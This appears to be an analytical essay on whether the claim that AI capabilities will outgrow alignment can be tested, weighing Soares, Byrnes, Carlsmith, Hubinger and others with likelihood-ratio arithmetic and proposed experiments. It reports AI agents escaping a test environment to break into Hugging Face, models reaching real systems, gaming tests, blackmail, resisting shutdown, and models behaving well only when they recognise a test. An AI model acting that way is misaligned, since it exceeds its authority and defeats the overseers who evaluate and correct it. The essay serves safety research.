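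The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 questions about science, general knowledge, coding and safety, repeating each question at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more its errors came from inconsistency. Harder questions explain part of this, since models spend longer on them. But even on the same question, a model's longer attempts were less consistent than its shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time to a question about being disconnected.

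Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

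If this continues, failures of advanced AI would look more like industrial accidents than the plans of a hostile agent. That would weaken Soares's argument that capability breaks alignment, because his argument depends on the AI having a persistent goal. It would have less effect on the broader claim that good conduct generalizes worse than skill.

The experiments do not test the situation that worries Soares most. Nearly all the questions had a known right answer, and the researchers believe their tasks rewarded roughly what people intended. They expect that where the training objective itself is wrong, the resulting bias would account for most of the error as models improve, because the other sources of error would shrink toward zero. The larger traffic agents that Pan and colleagues studied are an example of this.

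Inconsistency is also partly fixable. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and bias didn't change. Developers who use this method to make agents more dependable would reduce the erratic errors but not the systematic ones. The method works less well for actions in the world, which an agent often can't undo and retry.

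### What a flat alignment score can hide

Several things besides alignment change from one model to the next. Some make the trend in behavior look better than it is, and others make it look worse.

OpenAI reports that the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, with faster growth after a serious incident in July. If scores stay level while effort rises this much, each new model may be harder to align than the last. Or the extra work may not have had time to take effect.

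Newer models also get harder tasks and more freedom. One Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 coordinate more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days to build a prototype operating system. Suppose an older model breaks a rule once in 10,000 steps. If its tasks take 20 steps, it will break a rule in about 0.2% of them. A newer model that is ten times as reliable per step, but whose tasks take 100,000 steps, will break a rule in about 63% of them. Measured by the share of tasks with violations, the newer model would look much less aligned, even though it breaks rules less often per step.

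Evaluation awareness can hide a decline. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model recognizes a share *w* of its tests and always behaves well in those, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate *v*, then the measured rate is

*m* = (1 − *w*)*v*.

Suppose a model recognizes 50% of its tests and behaves well in all of those, but misbehaves in 4% of the others. Its measured rate of misbehavior is 2%. If the next model recognizes 75% of its tests and misbehaves in 8% of the others, the measured rate is still 2%, although the model misbehaves twice as often when it doesn't recognize a test. The real relationship is less simple because a model may recognize a test without changing its behavior. A model that shows more signs of awareness could also be writing down what earlier models noticed but didn't mention.

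Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder, so he takes similar scores from successive models as a sign that developers are falling behind. He would be right if the scores were distorted only by models recognizing tests. But if OpenAI's tests have also become longer or more difficult, the models could have improved without scoring better.

Developers also mostly evaluate their own models. They choose the tests, decide which results to publish, and sell the models they are judging. OpenAI's report that a model had got worse in some respects is somewhat reassuring, as is outside testing. But outside evaluators depend on the developer for access and may be unable to publish the evidence behind their conclusions, as METR's experience at Anthropic shows.

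User reports avoid some of these problems but have their own. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at extremely hard problems and poor at working out what the user wanted. He says most of the feedback was negative. If these reports are right, they show a gap between capability and alignment in everyday use. But people who post about a new model aren't a random sample, and they have no common scale for comparing it with older models.

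### Rare failures and greater harm

Estimating expected harm takes more than an accurate rate of misconduct, because expected harm is roughly that rate multiplied by the number of opportunities and the average damage per case. If the rate halves while opportunities triple and the average damage doubles, expected harm triples.

The incidents of 2026 matter mainly because of how much damage each one did. In July, OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached the systems of real organizations. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, too few to see on a graph of the percentage of runs without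 problems. The earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months.

An older model might have been equally inclined to leave its test but lacked the skill. In that case, the incidents happened because newer models are more skilled and faulty test environments gave them a way out. Without a record of earlier models' failed attempts, we can't tell whether the inclination is new.

The Hugging Face incident also counts against the idea that failures over long tasks will be mostly erratic, because the agents worked for many steps toward something their developers had not intended. One case doesn't refute a statistical trend, but it shows that a system that makes many erratic errors can also make a sustained and damaging one.

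Developers also have trouble finding rare misconduct before release. OpenAI tries to predict it by replaying about 1.3 million past conversations using a new model. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company acknowledges that this can't detect behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If people sent a model a billion messages a day, a fault just below that limit would appear almost 5,000 times a day. The method also relies on conversations with earlier models, so it can't cover requests that people make only once a model can handle them.

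### Which shapes fit?

Nobody can calculate the gap, *G*, for these models, because the published series measure skill and conduct on different tasks. We can only ask which shapes are consistent with these results.

The record of successive models is consistent with a widening gap between capabilities and alignment, if models' growing awareness of tests has hidden a slow decline in their behavior. It is also consistent with alignment keeping up and accidents happening occasionally because models now do longer and riskier work. Reports that a new model behaved about as well as the last one don't help decide between these explanations, because they are equally likely under both.

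A sudden change in the gap between capability and alignment is just as hard to rule out. Capability began improving faster in 2024. To find out whether conduct also changed direction then, we would need an alignment test that was given to models from both 2023 and 2026, with neither scoring at the top of the scale. The blackmail test doesn't work for this because scores have reached its limit, so it no longer shows whether newer models differ.

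The incidents fit reasonably well with an old weakness being suddenly exposed. Models gained the skill to reach systems outside their tests, which revealed behavior that nobody had been measuring. But a system that was always careless would leave much the same record as one with a hidden goal, except for how it behaved when it thought nobody was watching.

The record is evidence against a general collapse of good conduct as capabilities grow, which is what happens to OpenMind's system in Soares's story. No widely released model up to November 2026 has collapsed in this way, and users would have noticed even if the tests were poor. GPT-6.1 Astra could be a partial exception, but the public knows only that it exceeded its authorized scope. There are no public scores for comparing it with the models before and after it.

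## Do the smooth trends so far count against the claim?

Capabilities have improved fairly steadily for years, and no widely released model has lost its good conduct as OpenMind's system does. Whether this counts against the sharp left turn depends on what we should have expected by now if the claim were true. If Soares and his critics would have predicted the same record, we can't use it to decide which of them is right.

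### What Soares ruled out in advance

In a footnote to his 2022 post, Soares imagines a reader objecting that his view is unfalsifiable, because he will go on believing that alignment is hard even as evidence arrives that it is easy. He replies that some apparently good news, such as GPT learning to answer moral questions as well as it answers others, is not much evidence either way. He writes that he is "naming in advance some things that I wouldn't consider negative evidence", partly so that he can refer back to the post when people ask him to change his mind.

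Another footnote illustrates the point with chimps and squirrels. Chimps find it easier to follow human cues and learn from them. But if we gave both species much better minds, chimps would be no more likely than squirrels to eat purely for the sake of genetic fitness instead of from hunger. An animal's skill at picking up what people want tells us little about what it would pursue if it were more capable.

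Soares's argument about moral questions is strong. Answering them takes only knowledge, so he and his critics should both expect capable models to answer them well.

It is also better to say in advance which observations don't count against the claim than to explain them away afterwards, but a list of those doesn't tell anyone which observations would count. Soares mentions a few things that could change his mind, and he admits that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting him until it is too late. He says this is because we already have most of the advance evidence he expects. Critics find this suspicious because the same could be true of a false theory.

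Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this criticism most forcefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run an AI company, Mechanize, and open by saying that critics say their work endangers the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which relies on many of the same arguments as the 2022 post.

They ask for a theory that has made testable predictions about weaker systems, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models or how easily developers would get such capable models to behave in a friendly way. When the evidence came in, the two said their theory had been compatible with it all along.

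Critics complain that the sharp left turn can't be checked in advance, whereas an astronomer who predicts an asteroid strike can tell people where to point a telescope. People who defend Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the optimists' view is no easier to test if both sides expect the same behavior from every system before the turn. That is correct, but it doesn't justify confidence in either view. Observations that both sides expected give neither side a reason to become more confident, so near certainty of disaster would have to come from the arguments about training and evolution, which are themselves in dispute.

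### How far should a smooth record move a belief?

As with human evolution, we can weigh the smooth record with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record if a sharp left turn is coming divided by its probability if one isn't. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who gives the sharp left turn a 30% chance starts with odds of 3 to 7. The inputs in the following examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

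Suppose this person expects a late kink, in which capability and alignment improve together until some point beyond today's systems. If they are right, smooth trends up to now are very likely, say 0.90. They are not certain, because the kink could have come early. If the person is wrong, smooth trends have a probability of 0.95, since trends sometimes break for unrelated reasons. The new belief is

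(0.3 × 0.90) / (0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.270 / 0.935 ≈ 0.29.

Years of smooth progress have reduced the belief by about one percentage point.

Now suppose the person expects a gap that widens steadily with each generation. They should expect part of it to be visible already. The probability of finding no gap is then only 0.30 if they are right, and 0.90 if they are wrong. The new belief is

(0.3 × 0.30) / (0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.90) = 0.09 / 0.72 = 0.125.

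| Version of the claim | Observation | Probability if true | Probability if false | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late kink | Smooth trends so far | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29% |
| Steadily widening gap | No gap found | 0.30 | 0.90 | 12.5% |

The same years of data can reduce confidence in one version of the claim by more than half while barely changing confidence in another. People who disagree about whether the trends refute the sharp left turn may therefore just have different versions in mind.

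Many people probably give some credence to both versions. Suppose the 30% consists of 20% for a late kink and 10% for a widening gap. Suppose also that the record so far, with smooth trends and no gap found, had a probability of 0.90 under either a late kink or no turn at all, but 0.30 under a widening gap. The late kink then ends up at about 21% and the widening gap at about 4%. The total falls only slightly, to 25%, but the late kink's share of it rises from two-thirds to six-sevenths. To an outsider, this can look like changing the prediction to avoid the evidence, because the remaining pessimists mostly predict a failure that nobody could have seen yet. The shift is legitimate as long as they also accept the fall in the total.

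Continued smooth progress would eventually count against a late kink too. The figure of 0.90 assumes that most of the places where the kink could occur still lie ahead. Suppose instead that the kink is equally likely to occur in any of ten generations, and that progress is sure to be smooth if the claim is false. Confidence in the claim then falls from 30% to 18% after five smooth generations, and to 4% after nine. Soares gave neither a date nor a measurable threshold, so nobody can say how many of the ten have passed. But someone who expects the kink later after every smooth release, and never becomes less confident, is ignoring the evidence.

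The fall to 12.5% also assumes that the test would probably find a gap if there were one. Published tests measure skill and conduct on different tasks, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Given these problems, someone might raise the probability of finding nothing, despite a real gap, from 0.30 to 0.70. Belief then falls only to 25%. Good measurements could count strongly against a steadily widening gap, but the existing ones are weaker evidence.

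### Has the turn begun?

Byrnes argued the point with a reader in the comments under his 2025 review. The reader expected scaling to be gradual and cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for a model's initial training grows as the 20th power of its accuracy. On that estimate, a 10% gain in accuracy takes almost seven times as much computing power. The reader concluded that developers would get some experience with each generation of models before the next one, and could correct whatever they found missing. The reader made an exception for large algorithmic advances, and especially for AI that improves itself without people.

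Byrnes restated this argument as "there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet", which he admitted was uncharitable. The reader replied that the point was only about speed, and that if each model is just 10% more capable than the last, methods that align one will probably align the next.

In reply, Byrnes argued that capability can grow without scaling. People today make nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains their ancestors used to make stone tools 100,000 years ago. Humanity made this progress without anyone outside supplying bigger brains or better training data, whereas language models have improved because people keep supplying bigger models and better data. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the change from systems that can't learn autonomously without limit to systems that can. He distinguishes this change from AI automating AI research, which he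 compares to early humans breeding more intelligent descendants.

Byrnes said that on this definition the turn had not started, so the arguments about whether alignment would survive it were untested, and nobody could settle them by observing the models of the time. The reader accepted the distinction and found the prospect frightening, but still thought that if progress is continuous, a left turn without any warning would be surprising. They ended up agreeing on a good deal, since Byrnes also expects the transition to take longer than a single training run.

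Byrnes is right that a smooth scaling curve is mainly evidence about scaling. If autonomous learning is a separate kind of progress, years of smooth scaling are about as likely whether or not a sharp left turn is coming. A system would probably learn a little by itself before it learned a lot, and people could notice. That is a reason to expect warning in the future, but it doesn't make the existing record evidence about a transition that hasn't begun.

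The answer therefore depends largely on whether the sharp left turn has begun. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes judged the public models of January 2025 and allowed that unreleased ones might already be different. Since then, agents have worked for days at a time. Copies of Fable 5.2, for example, spent eight days building a prototype operating system and left code that other copies could build on, which is a kind of accumulation. But a person set the goal, and one completed project doesn't show that the system could go on gaining knowledge indefinitely. If newer systems meet Byrnes's definition, he can no longer set their behavior aside, whether it is good or bad.

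Pope considers past trends more representative, since he expects none of the eleven advances on his list to break existing alignment techniques. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a network's internal structure, such as tools for reading its computations, because a new design may need new tools. He also thinks it is riskier for AIs to keep refining their own training data than to help design better networks. A model's values come largely from its data, and training each model on the outputs of the last could have effects that are hard to foresee.

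Pope's caution about self-refined data matters because Byrnes worries about a similar process. One reader also objected that the advances on Pope's list were small and that his techniques only had to change models slightly. A harder alignment problem might need stronger techniques, which could be easier to break.

Pope's list is good evidence against the view that alignment methods are so fragile that every advance breaks them. It is much weaker evidence against Soares's view, because even if he is right, we would expect RLHF to keep working after someone finds a better rule for choosing the size of a network.

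### Before and after

In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote at length, Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives a more general reason for discounting today's evidence. The book argues that before a certain point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After that point, it could succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work after it, the first time.

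This argument can hold even if capability grows smoothly. It requires only that the AI at some point gains an option it never had, and that its earlier behavior is weak evidence of how it will behave with that option. A bank clerk may be honest, but their record doesn't prove it if they have never had the key to the vault.

Barnett and colleagues deny that any such line exists. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off, yet it can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a long middle range, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and people can find and correct problems along the way. As an example, they say OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Yudkowsky and Soares had compared a slow increase in capability to enslaved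 dragons that grow up slowly and roast their owners once they are adults. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

The middle range, like any smaller incidents before a disaster, gives warning only if AIs don't hide their goals until they are sure of winning.

A commenter quoted under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that the two situations differ but asks whether the difference matters, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The comparison is fair for a system whose conduct doesn't depend on what it could get away with, but not for one that could advance its goals by taking over. Unlike the machine in Australia, such a system has a reason to behave differently once it can succeed.

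Joe Carlsmith replies to the book in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He published it shortly before joining Anthropic and says he was speaking only for himself. He finds it plausible that today's training methods give AIs motives that no person would have, but he doubts that this makes disaster the default outcome. He argues that developers only need an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power, which leaves more room for error than needing one whose values they would trust to run the universe.

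He compares this to recognizing cats. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, particularly on pictures designed to fool them, but they can still be reliable enough on ordinary photographs that differ from their training data. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. That AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation where dishonesty would help it gain power. Two people can also disagree about what counts as honest in unusual cases without either of them being dishonest.

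The analogy depends on how the AI uses the concept. An AI that searches for the most "schmonest" possible world might choose a terrible one, much as a search for the most cat-like image might not produce a cat. An AI that merely rejects options it classifies as "unschmonest" relies much less on the concept being exactly right. Carlsmith therefore thinks slight errors are less dangerous in rules about actions than in long-term goals, but he would like to see more rigorous arguments about this.

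Carlsmith also questions how much has to change between the point when an AI has no opportunity to do serious harm and the point when it does. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it is more intelligent and has more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could separate the increase in intelligence from the increase in options. They could make the AI more capable while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, test it thoroughly at its new level, and only then give it more freedom. The AI would still face new options, but developers would already have tested it at that level of intelligence.

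His plan requires developers to be patient, and Byrnes would object that an AI that learns on the job doesn't keep the same mind. The most serious difficulty is that the AI may be deliberately behaving well to get through testing, in which case its results at the new level are worthless, however small the step. Cat classifiers don't raise this problem, because they don't try to mislead people about how they will treat later photographs. Carlsmith is very worried about such deception but sets it aside for this part of the argument.

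Carlsmith therefore gives a reason why present evidence might carry over if the AI isn't scheming. He still calls it "extremely scary" to rely on strange motives in very powerful systems, and wants people to use earlier AIs to find a safer method.

### Well aligned now, harder later

Some researchers at AI companies think current models are fairly well aligned but still worry about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that most of today's large language models are "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would want, he would probably pick Claude, though he would find the choice close. But he thinks developers have so far faced only the easy versions of the alignment problem.

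In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance of catastrophe from three possible sources of misalignment. He gave 5–10% to the initial training on text producing a misaligned agent by itself, and 10–15% to later reinforcement learning bringing out a bad character the model had learned to imitate. He gave 20–25% to reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because these tasks reward a system for gathering resources and influence.

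Since then, models have grown much larger without the initial training producing such an agent, and Hubinger has cut that estimate to 1–5%. The midpoint of his estimate fell from 7.5% to 3%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.4, nearly as strong as the ratio of one-third in the example of a widening gap. He still considers training on long tasks the greatest concern. Developers had done little of it in 2025, so its dangers shouldn't have appeared yet, and the good news so far has had little effect on his view of them.

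Hubinger also offers a conjecture about why bad characters might become harder to detect. A language model can imitate many characters, including its own guess at how a superintelligent AI would behave. A weak model plays that part badly, so reinforcement learning favors simpler characters, such as the AIs of popular fiction. When one of these is misaligned, it tends to do something melodramatic, like blackmail, and explain why in its written reasoning. A more capable model could play a superintelligence well enough for training to select that character, and a misaligned version would be much better at hiding its misalignment. A commenter doubts this will happen, because the training data contain no real superintelligence to imitate.

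The same commenter proposed that each aligned model could help supervise the next one, which would be only slightly more intelligent. Hubinger replied that capabilities grow smoothly but exponentially, so each step is larger than the last. Another commenter asked what scale he was using. If an AI's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, it gains 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, recent gains have been about the same each year. Neither scale measures how difficult it is to supervise a more intelligent system, so we can't tell from a smooth curve on either one whether the plan would work.

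Hubinger also expects the dangerous point to come earlier than the book suggests. A model far too weak to take over could still sabotage safety research, and if it helped design its successor, it could align the successor to its own goals.

Other researchers have made similar judgments. Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. David Dalrymple, another safety researcher, finds current models more aligned than he expected, but he still puts the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival at 5% or higher.

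According to *Alignment is not solved*, developers can still read what their models write, and they depend on this to create training data, review the models' conduct and judge their own progress. Once they can no longer understand what a model is doing, they would be trying to raise its score on a test that they can't inspect and don't fully trust. There are already signs of trouble with hard tasks that have no clear-cut answers, where a good part of a year's research on supervising advanced models produced little progress.

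Like Soares, these researchers don't think the lessons of the past apply to the future. Hubinger's version is easier to test because he says which conditions are missing so far. Developers are giving models increasingly long tasks. If they also train models on long real-world tasks, and the models remain well behaved and people can still check that they are, he will have to lower his largest estimate, as he already lowered his smallest.

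### The same standard for good and bad conduct

Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often "try to have the evidence both ways". They treat the threats and declarations of love from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as a sign that alignment is hard, but they don't treat the rarity of such episodes as a sign that it is easy. He doesn't object to using the episodes purely as illustrations, but he thinks anyone who counts them as evidence should also count the cases where models behave well.

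This follows from the arithmetic. In the example of a widening gap, finding no gap had a probability of 0.30 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. Finding one must then have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.10, which would raise belief from 30% to 75%. The person expects to find no gap with probability 0.72 and to find one with probability 0.28, and

0.72 × 12.5% + 0.28 × 75% = 30%.

If finding a gap between how far capabilities and alignment generalize would strengthen someone's belief in the sharp left turn, failing to find one must weaken it. Before looking, they can't expect the evidence to move their belief in one direction on average.

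The two changes can differ in size, as Carlsmith acknowledges. In this example, belief would rise by 45 points or fall by 17.5. Because serious incidents are rare, a pessimist may reasonably react more strongly to one of them than to one uneventful week. But the small reductions add up over many uneventful weeks.

Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement is hard to reconcile with this standard. It lists six kinds of misconduct by AI models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery, and treats them as just what a theory of alien drives predicts. But it also calls language models "noisy sources of evidence" and says that a model's claim to be friendly proves little, because developers trained it to seem friendly.

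This asymmetry has a reasonable defense. Training makes friendly talk likely whatever goals a model has, whereas misconduct occurs in spite of training and may reveal more about those goals. But this defense applies only to conduct that developers trained directly, not to good conduct that spreads to unfamiliar tasks. For example, after OpenAI rewarded good traits in health conversations, its model cheated less on coding problems. Carlsmith counts this kind of generalization as real but limited evidence that alignment can carry over.

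Barnett and colleagues go too far in the other direction. They compare suspicion of friendly AIs to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office. We trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about people and why they bake. We know much less about why a model behaves as it does, and nobody selected the coworker from millions of candidates for seeming generous. They also argue that the theory most naturally predicts AIs plotting to kill everyone, yet millions of people use AIs every day and rarely if ever catch one doing so. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to turn on people once it could succeed, so the absence of such plots among today's weaker models is about as likely if their theory is true as if it is false.

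The misconduct so far is also limited evidence for the particular danger Soares describes. Barnett and colleagues consider every item on the list recognizably human. Carlsmith observes that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for understandable reasons, such as finishing a task or being helpful, and that none has clearly gone rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits his description, since METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. The attack is evidence that capable agents can go far beyond what their developers intended, but it is much weaker evidence about whether aligned systems will lose their alignment as they become more general.

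If the good conduct of today's models is weak evidence against a late turn because they haven't reached it, their bad conduct is also weak evidence for one. Similarly, optimists who dismiss the Hugging Face attack because it began in an artificial test should give just as little weight to good scores from artificial tests.

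## What observations would test the claim?

In a footnote to his 2022 post, Soares says two kinds of evidence could change his mind. One is a technical understanding of intelligence, which could undermine his model of the sharp left turn. The other is AI passing certain capability thresholds without taking the turn. He can't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognize them when he sees them. A full superintelligence that had never taken the turn would convince him, but too late to affect what he works on.

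Critics can test little with a threshold that only Soares would recognize. His follow-up post is more specific about the understanding required. It says that tools for reading a network's internals would solve the hard part of alignment only if they still worked on difficult concepts after the turn, if the AI's design made it easy to aim, and if the tools revealed enough to aim it. He doubts each of these conditions would hold. His colleague Rob Bensinger adds in a comment that real mastery would let researchers roughly follow what a chimpanzee was thinking and verify that it had the right kinds of goals. Soares guessed in 2022 that the research he considered most relevant would take a century at its existing pace.

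The same post contains a prediction that people could check sooner. Soares imagines using brain scans to study mammals as they evolve. The scans are enough to understand vision all the way up to primates, but not the language and abstract mathematics that come later. He expects tools for reading AI systems to fail in a similar way when capabilities start to generalize. Researchers could test this by building a tool for one model and trying it on the next, especially on concepts the older model lacked. If such tools kept working as models mastered new fields, Soares would have one less reason to expect people to lose control.

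### Where the gains come from

Soares also answers an objection he attributes to the alignment researcher Vivek Hebbar, though he warns that he may be misrepresenting Hebbar's view. The objection is that each step of training teaches a system a little about how to succeed and a little about what to aim for, so a good enough training objective should make the system capable and aligned together. Soares replies that this assumes all the gains in ability come from training, whereas he expects many to come from elsewhere, since much of what modern humans can do is recorded in textbooks rather than in genes.

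Researchers could measure how much a model improves outside training by fixing its weights, giving it notes, tools and the results of its earlier work, and testing it on unfamiliar tasks. If these gains stayed small compared with the gains from training, even in systems that mastered new fields, the mechanism Soares describes would not be responsible for those systems' abilities. If the gains outside training grew large, good results from ordinary training would be weaker evidence of how a model will behave later.

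A commenter asked Soares whether smooth scaling laws for in-context learning would change his mind. In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using material in its input, without any change to its weights. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size or the resources used to train it. Soares doesn't appear to have replied. He expects little further evidence before a sharp left turn, so such a law would probably change his view only slightly.

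A smooth law would be good evidence against a sudden jump in this way of learning, which resembles autonomous learning more closely than training does. It wouldn't show whether alignment keeps up. The law might also depend on how researchers prompt the models. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models in 2022 on a task called Web of Lies. With ordinary instructions, models of every size scored about 50%, no better than guessing. When the instructions included examples of step-by-step reasoning, scores rose smoothly with size, from about 45% to nearly 100%.

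### Can researchers study the failure in advance?

Some failures may be possible only in a system that is already able to take over. Paul Christiano argued about this with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture in December 2022. Christiano was almost certain that researchers could study reward hacking in the laboratory first and measure whether a remedy worked in a way that should carry over to an attempted takeover. Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later, is harder to study. Christiano still thought that if it turned out to be a problem, researchers had a better than even chance of studying it beforehand.

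One proposed experiment places AIs under a weak overseer in a small simulated setting. An AI can cheat to get reward, and the overseer corrects it when it does, but a sufficiently capable AI can disable the overseer. Researchers would look for AIs that behave well at every lower level of ability and then disable the overseer without any earlier failed attempts. That result would reproduce on a small scale the sudden change that Yudkowsky expects from a system good at concealment. If weaker AIs made clumsy attempts first, researchers would have more reason to expect warnings in the real world.

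Christiano acknowledged a weakness in this method. Training with human raters might prevent bad conduct only until the AI surpasses them. Language models learn a lot from human text about what people can catch, so they may behave well under an artificially weak overseer but still fail later under a human one.

Alfour doubted that laboratory results would carry over at all. He expected a system that learns and acts in the real world to begin storing knowledge in new ways, for instance in notes on the internet, where tools for reading its neural network would miss it. Christiano asked how often Alfour expected such changes. If they are common, Christiano argued, researchers can study many of them before a dangerous one occurs, but if there will be just one, Alfour needs to explain why it should come at the same time as the danger.

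Christiano and Alfour also disagreed about whether a supervisor could keep up with a planner. Christiano described a planner that proposes actions and a supervisor that helps a person judge what those actions would do. Both share one network and learn from the same data. Alfour imagined that the supervisor could judge plans up to a day ahead, and that the planner then learned to plan years ahead and got a harmful plan approved. Christiano replied that whatever let the planner plan further ahead could also let the supervisor judge further ahead, and he asked for a mechanism that would help only one of them.

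Researchers could use harmless tasks to test Alfour's worry that the ability to plan will generalize further than the ability to judge plans. They could train a planner and a supervisor on plans that last up to a day, then compare how well the planner makes week-long plans with how well the supervisor finds the faults in them. If planning repeatedly generalized further, the worry would have experimental support.

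By the end, Alfour and Christiano agreed on a main source of their disagreement. Alfour feared that a well-aligned network and its tools would together form a larger system that nobody had aligned. Christiano agreed that RLHF and interpretability wouldn't help much with this, but he thought well-aligned AIs would be better able than people to deal with it. A convincing test would therefore have to cover the whole system, including the network, its memory and its tools.

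Another approach is to look for signs of dangerous behavior before a model acts on it. In an online discussion of emergent abilities, one researcher proposed writing hundreds of multiple-choice questions about a behavior such as seeking power, and recording the probability that each model assigns to the dangerous answer. If that probability rose from 0.1% to 1% and then to 5% over three generations, developers would have a warning even though the models rarely chose that answer. A critic objected that smooth curves underlie many abilities, whether or not they later jump, so the curves may not show which ones will. Researchers could check this by asking forecasters to predict the hidden results of large models from the results of smaller ones. A falling probability would be less informative than a rising one, because a model may have learned to recognize the questions.

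### What each version predicts

The versions of the claim make different predictions about the retention ratios for capability (*C*) and alignment (*A*), and about the gap between them (*G*).

| Version | What it predicts before the turn | What would count against it | Could the result arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening gap | *G* grows with each generation and is already measurable | *G* stays near zero over several generations while *C* rises in distant domains | Yes, because part of the gap appears early |
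| Kink | *G* stays near zero, then starts to grow at a definite point | *A* keeps up with *C* beyond the level where the forecast put the kink | Perhaps, if months or several models separate the kink from the danger |
| Discontinuity | *G* stays near zero until one system has a large gap | Systems fill the whole range up to far generalization, and none has a large gap | Probably not, unless the jump first happens in a weak or well-contained system |
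| Hidden weakness exposed late | Ordinary tests give good results, but the system would misbehave where it could gain by it and expected to succeed | Good conduct when the system believes it has such an opportunity, and reliable tools that find the intended goals inside it | Yes, if researchers can build convincing opportunities or read its goals |

For the kink and the discontinuity, the evidence against the claim is informative only if the forecaster has said how far capabilities must generalize.

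### A test with held-out domains

A direct test would measure both retention ratios in several successive models. For example, a developer could choose twelve domains and keep four of them, including laboratory chemistry, out of both capability training and alignment training. If models learned good conduct in all twelve domains but skills in only eight, *A* would look too high because the test would compare familiar conduct with unfamiliar skill. OpenAI's experiment with health conversations didn't match the two kinds of training in this way.

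Every task should test both skill and conduct. For example, an agent might have to complete a series of chemistry experiments without exceeding a limit on a hazardous ingredient. The developer would score whether the agent got the right result, kept to the limit, reported failed experiments honestly and stopped when told to. In some tasks, breaking the limit should make the experiment easier, because we learn little about how an agent would act under pressure if it has nothing to gain by disobeying.

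A competent system with the wrong goal could still distort the results. In CoinRun, an agent that runs skillfully past the coin looks incompetent if researchers measure skill by the number of coins it collects. Measured capability (*C*) would then fall along with measured alignment (*A*), and the gap between them would seem smaller than it is.

A comment on *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) suggests a way to measure a system's skill separately from its goal. Researchers would first use the system's behavior in the new situation to infer which reward it seems to be pursuing. They would then train a new system on that reward and measure skill by the number of training steps it needs to do equally well. A system that stands still would look perfect at standing still, but it would score low on skill because a new system could match it almost immediately. The first step is difficult because many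 different rewards can fit the same behavior.

The test also needs enough tasks to detect a gap. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of trained tasks and 60% of held-out ones, and behaves as intended in 90% of trained tasks and 81% of held-out ones. Then *C* = 0.75, *A* = 0.90 and *G* = −0.15. With 1,000 tasks of each kind, and assuming independent errors, the sampling error in *G* is about ±0.06. The true uncertainty is larger, since four domains may not represent all the others. At that sample size, adding domains is likely to help more than adding tasks.

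Both sides should publish their forecasts before the first model is ready. One might predict that *G* will rise by 0.04 per generation, and the other that it will stay at zero or below. After five generations, the forecasts would differ by at least 0.20, well beyond the margin of 0.06. Both sides should also agree on the scoring rules and on what to do if models start to get perfect scores. An outside group could hold the tests and give every generation new tasks of the same kind and difficulty. Anyone who expects a kink would have to name a value of *C* by which it should appear.

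### Leaks and recognized tests

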